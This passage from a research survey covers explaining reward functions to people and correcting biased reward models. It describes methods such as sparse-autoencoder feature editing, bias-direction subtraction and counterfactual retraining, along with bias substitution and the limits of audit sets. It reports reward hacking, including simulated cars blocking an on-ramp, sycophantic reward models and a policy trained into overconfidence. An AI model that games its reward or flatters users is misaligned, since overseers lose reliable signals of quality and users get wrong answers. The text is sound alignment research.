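An explanation of a reward helps only if the reader can use it to spot a fault. Most studies of this have used games and robots. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's approach significantly better than the group that saw neither.

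The agent also wrongly predicted penalties for attacking friendly units when it was attacking enemies, a fault left over from random moves during training. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all of them had seen the bars. More information didn't always help participants predict the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the group with no explanation did best. Some participants said the displays confused them.

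In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah proposed ways to measure how well people understand a reward. Their *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Stating the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of the information increased mental effort. For complex rewards, grouping related features made the task easier.

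Software can produce such groupings. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) chose groupings that keep as much information as possible about the reward and as little as possible about the individual features. In two sets of experiments, more complex groupings took more effort, and people understood the reward better when the grouping predicted it more accurately. For one of the two measures of understanding, the link with accuracy appeared only in the experiments with simpler pictures.

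Explanations might also improve the corrections people give. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study of this with a real robot arm. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot explained which feature of its task it had not learned well, such as keeping away from a laptop. In the comparison condition, the robot acted on its current reward while people watched for failures. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead tested its explanations on a neural network standing in for a person, which shows that the explanations contain usable information but not that a person could use it.

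There is less evidence for language models. Chen and colleagues use AI judges to check whether a plain-language objective is clear enough to score answers by. Their studies with people also confirmed that their objectives had a significantly stronger causal link to the trained policy's behaviour than objectives from rival methods did. But if people and AI judges apply the same wording differently, an objective could pass the clarity check and still mislead an inspector.

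## Correcting a reward model and testing the correction

The simplest correction is to stop using a faulty reward, as OpenAI did with the signal behind ChatGPT's goblins. But this also discards whatever the reward measured correctly. Researchers have therefore tried to remove a single bias and keep the rest of the reward model. Their methods mostly work on an audit set, the fixed collection of prompts and replies on which developers examine a reward model. They are much less certain to improve a policy that trains on the corrected scores.

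### Editing readable features

A person can edit what a reward model rewards only if they can find the relevant part of it. Inside the model, each prompt and reply becomes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and a single concept may be spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Developers train it to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero entries, which tends to give each entry in the longer list, called a feature, one recognisable meaning.

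Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i \, z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active for the reply, and $w_i$ is its weight, which SARM learns from ordinary preference data. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one reply. GPT-4o labels a feature by reading passages that activate it. For instance, a feature labelled "harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight, so it lowers the score when active.

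To test editing, the researchers took the feature most closely associated with safe replies and multiplied its weight by a constant. The preferred replies to safety prompts in the RewardBench 2 benchmark then scored higher. The scores of all other replies, including the rejected replies to the same prompts, barely changed. The readable design did not reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on the benchmark, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3.

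The person decides which preference to change and by how much, while software finds and labels the features. The labels need checking. One feature labelled as ethical considerations also responded to a stock closing line inviting further questions, so increasing its weight might reward polite endings as well as attention to ethics.

SARM is a new reward model, but similar edits are possible in existing ones. To correct a preference for formatting such as bold type and bullet points, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reused sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the underlying language model. A language model wrote 500 pairs of replies with the same content, one formatted and one plain, and the researchers checked 50 pairs by hand. Software then picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward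 model scored a reply.

Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard cases, where the wrong answer had the better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points on easy cases, where the right answer had the better formatting, and by 1.0 point where the formatting was equal. Some loss on easy cases is expected, because the bias had been helping there. But each reward model needs its own check. When the researchers switched off features in one model that they had found in another, its accuracy on easy cases dropped from 91.9% to 54.2%.

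### Subtracting a measured bias

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed biases without a sparse autoencoder. They took examples with and without an unwanted feature, averaged the reward model's last-layer activations for each group, and calculated the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction $p$ that stands for the bias. For a new reply with activations $h$, the method computes the score from

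$$h' = h - \alpha \, (p \cdot h) \, p$$

where $p \cdot h$ measures how far the reply's activations point in that direction. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes this component entirely, and a smaller value removes part of it.

The person chooses the bias and designs the contrast, and software does the rest. To measure length bias, the researchers had a language model write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school maths problems, both about 170 to 180 words long. The model then padded the correct answer to almost 480 words. Padding should not affect whether the reward model prefers the correct answer.

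The researchers tested five reward models. Subtraction reduced the biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty in all five, and a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list in three. Before the correction, accuracy was 22.6% lower on average when the correct answer began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they could get right and hedged answers higher on those they got wrong. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

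The length tests also showed that earlier developers had overcorrected. The oldest reward model favoured padded answers, but several newer ones, trained on data selected to discourage verbosity, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Subtraction can also overcorrect. In one test, the reward model chose between low, medium and high stated confidence for an answer, and the researchers measured how well this choice correlated with correctness. Full subtraction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, which did better with weaker subtraction.

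The reward models were sycophantic. When a user suggested a wrong answer, they preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Subtraction could not reduce this sycophancy without making the reward models worse in other ways, such as agreeing less with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as resistant to the method. This preference was weak on average but present in all five reward models.

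Sun and colleagues argue that effective debiasing requires a sparse autoencoder, because a simpler subtraction reduced accuracy in their tests to 48–60%, close to chance. But they subtracted the same full vector from every reply, in each layer they targeted. Fein and colleagues remove only as much of the direction as each reply contains, and only in the last layer. Sun and colleagues' poor results may therefore be due to their crude form of subtraction.

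### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also teach the reward model to ignore a feature. In a method from He and colleagues, developers start with pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. They use GPT-4o to add the unwanted feature to the rejected reply and leave the preferred one unchanged. For example, GPT-4o might make "You can expect around 70% accuracy" more assertive by changing "can" to "should". The developers then remove pairs in which the rejected reply is no longer clearly worse and retrain the reward model in the usual way.

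They compared the result with retraining on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The figures are accuracies on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists reward hacking:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

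The counterfactual pairs improved every model the most, but ordinary data alone produced more than half as much improvement in each. On a separate test of general ability, one model improved and two got slightly worse.

People supplied the original preferences, while language models grouped the candidate biases and did the rewriting and filtering. A person could usefully check whether each feature is really a fault. For example, one of the six features that the researchers found in RM-Mistral-7B was the use of precise uncertainty ranges, which are misleading when invented but valuable when justified. Because the added feature always appears in the rejected reply, the reward model may also learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. Including pairs in which both replies have the feature should reduce this risk.

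### Repairing a reward with new feedback

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from rewards that people had written by hand instead of fitting them to preferences. In a traffic simulation, the written reward was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles could not merge. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction $g$:

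$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{written}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

As before, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$. The person writes the initial reward and supplies a reference policy, which may be poor. Software trains a new policy on the current reward and shows the person its behaviour next to the reference policy's. The person says which behaviour is better, the software refits $g$, and the cycle repeats. The fitting keeps $g$ close to zero when the initial reward already ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise mostly lowers the reward for the worse behaviour.

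The method matched or beat every alternative in four simulated tasks: managing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and watering tomatoes on a small grid. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, which generally needed more comparisons to do well. But the comparisons were simulated using the true reward, so the study did not test how human mistakes would affect the method. In the insulin task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

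People can also correct a reward by demonstrating what they want. In the robot-arm study from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 participants guided the arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. The robot's reward neglected a different feature in each of two tasks. For each task, participants gave three demonstrations after the robot had named the neglected feature, three after it had shown its current behaviour, and three without help from the robot. On a normalised scale, the reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 when the robot showed its behaviour and by 0.018 without help.

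The explanation alone did not improve the reward. The learning software also had to rely on the new demonstrations mainly for the feature the robot had named, and on the old ones for the rest. When it treated all demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with the explanation. Participants seem to have controlled the other features less carefully, and these varied more in their demonstrations. The researchers made sure that the robot named the right feature, so the study did not test whether software could identify it from people's own demonstrations. Participants did not find the task significantly less demanding with the explanation, and as many preferred seeing the robot's current behaviour as preferred the explanation.

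### When one bias replaces another

Correcting one feature of a reward can also cause trouble elsewhere when a policy trains on it. Suppose a policy can write three replies to a prompt, and only B is long:

| Reply | True value | Original score | Score after a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An inspector whose audit set contains only replies A and B sees that the reward model overrates B, and subtracts 1.2 from B's score for its length. Both scores now equal the true values, so the correction looks perfect on the audit set. But C, which might be a short, confident and wrong answer, now has the highest score. A policy that always finds the top-scoring reply therefore switches from B, with a true value of 0.8, to C, with a true value of 0.2. The reward model already overrated C before the correction, but this did no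 harm while B scored higher.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, named this problem and produced it in a real training run. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for 600 steps, using scores from a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in the reply, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

As the penalty increased, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less reliable as a predictor of whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these problems.

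Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy. The pressure to write less may also have harmed accuracy in other ways, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

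### Why the audit set is not enough

In the example with three replies, the result depends on whether the initial model ever writes C. If it does, training makes C more common and the correction backfires. If it doesn't, the policy settles on A and the correction succeeds. The audit set of A and B looks the same in both cases.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. A successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce the same results on an audit set, so an inspector can't distinguish them using any score calculated from that set alone, even if the inspector knows the true reward of every reply in it. In an overcorrection, quality falls without a shift to another unwanted feature, for example because a length penalty removes useful detail.

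The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that audit scores are usually misleading. It still weakens the evidence for several of the methods above, because RewardBench 2, RM-Bench (which Sun and colleagues used) and RewardHackBench all test reward models on fixed replies. The results for SARM, SteerRM and retraining on counterfactual pairs therefore show that the corrections worked on those replies, but not what a policy would learn from the corrected scores.

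### Testing the correction on new outputs

A better test is to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then compare their outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the change in true quality and the change in every other unwanted feature is enough to classify the result.

| Change in quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
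|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| No change | No practical effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers can sometimes test a correction without a full training run by using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two starting models from different families and measuring at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. If no program can check correctness, people have to read the new outputs, which takes as much work as any other output review.

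They also recommend reporting whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to confirm that the correction succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's outputs but did not report the side effects needed to confirm success, and the other thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence, although a length penalty is likely to affect it.

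One of the five is the subtraction method of Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey. In best-of-N tests, it improved the chosen replies for four of the five reward models. Another is a length correction by Zeyu Huang and colleagues. Across all prompts together, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from differences between replies to the same prompt. When replies to the same prompt were compared, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the link between length and score was stronger than before the correction.

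Even the better test covers only the features that developers measure. A correction could leave length, confidence and sycophancy unchanged and still push a policy towards inventing details. The test also compares averages, so it can miss a feature that becomes more common on some prompts and less common on others. People should therefore do some of the reading without a fixed list of faults. If they notice a new bias, correcting it changes the reward again, so developers need to repeat the test with a policy optimised against the new reward.
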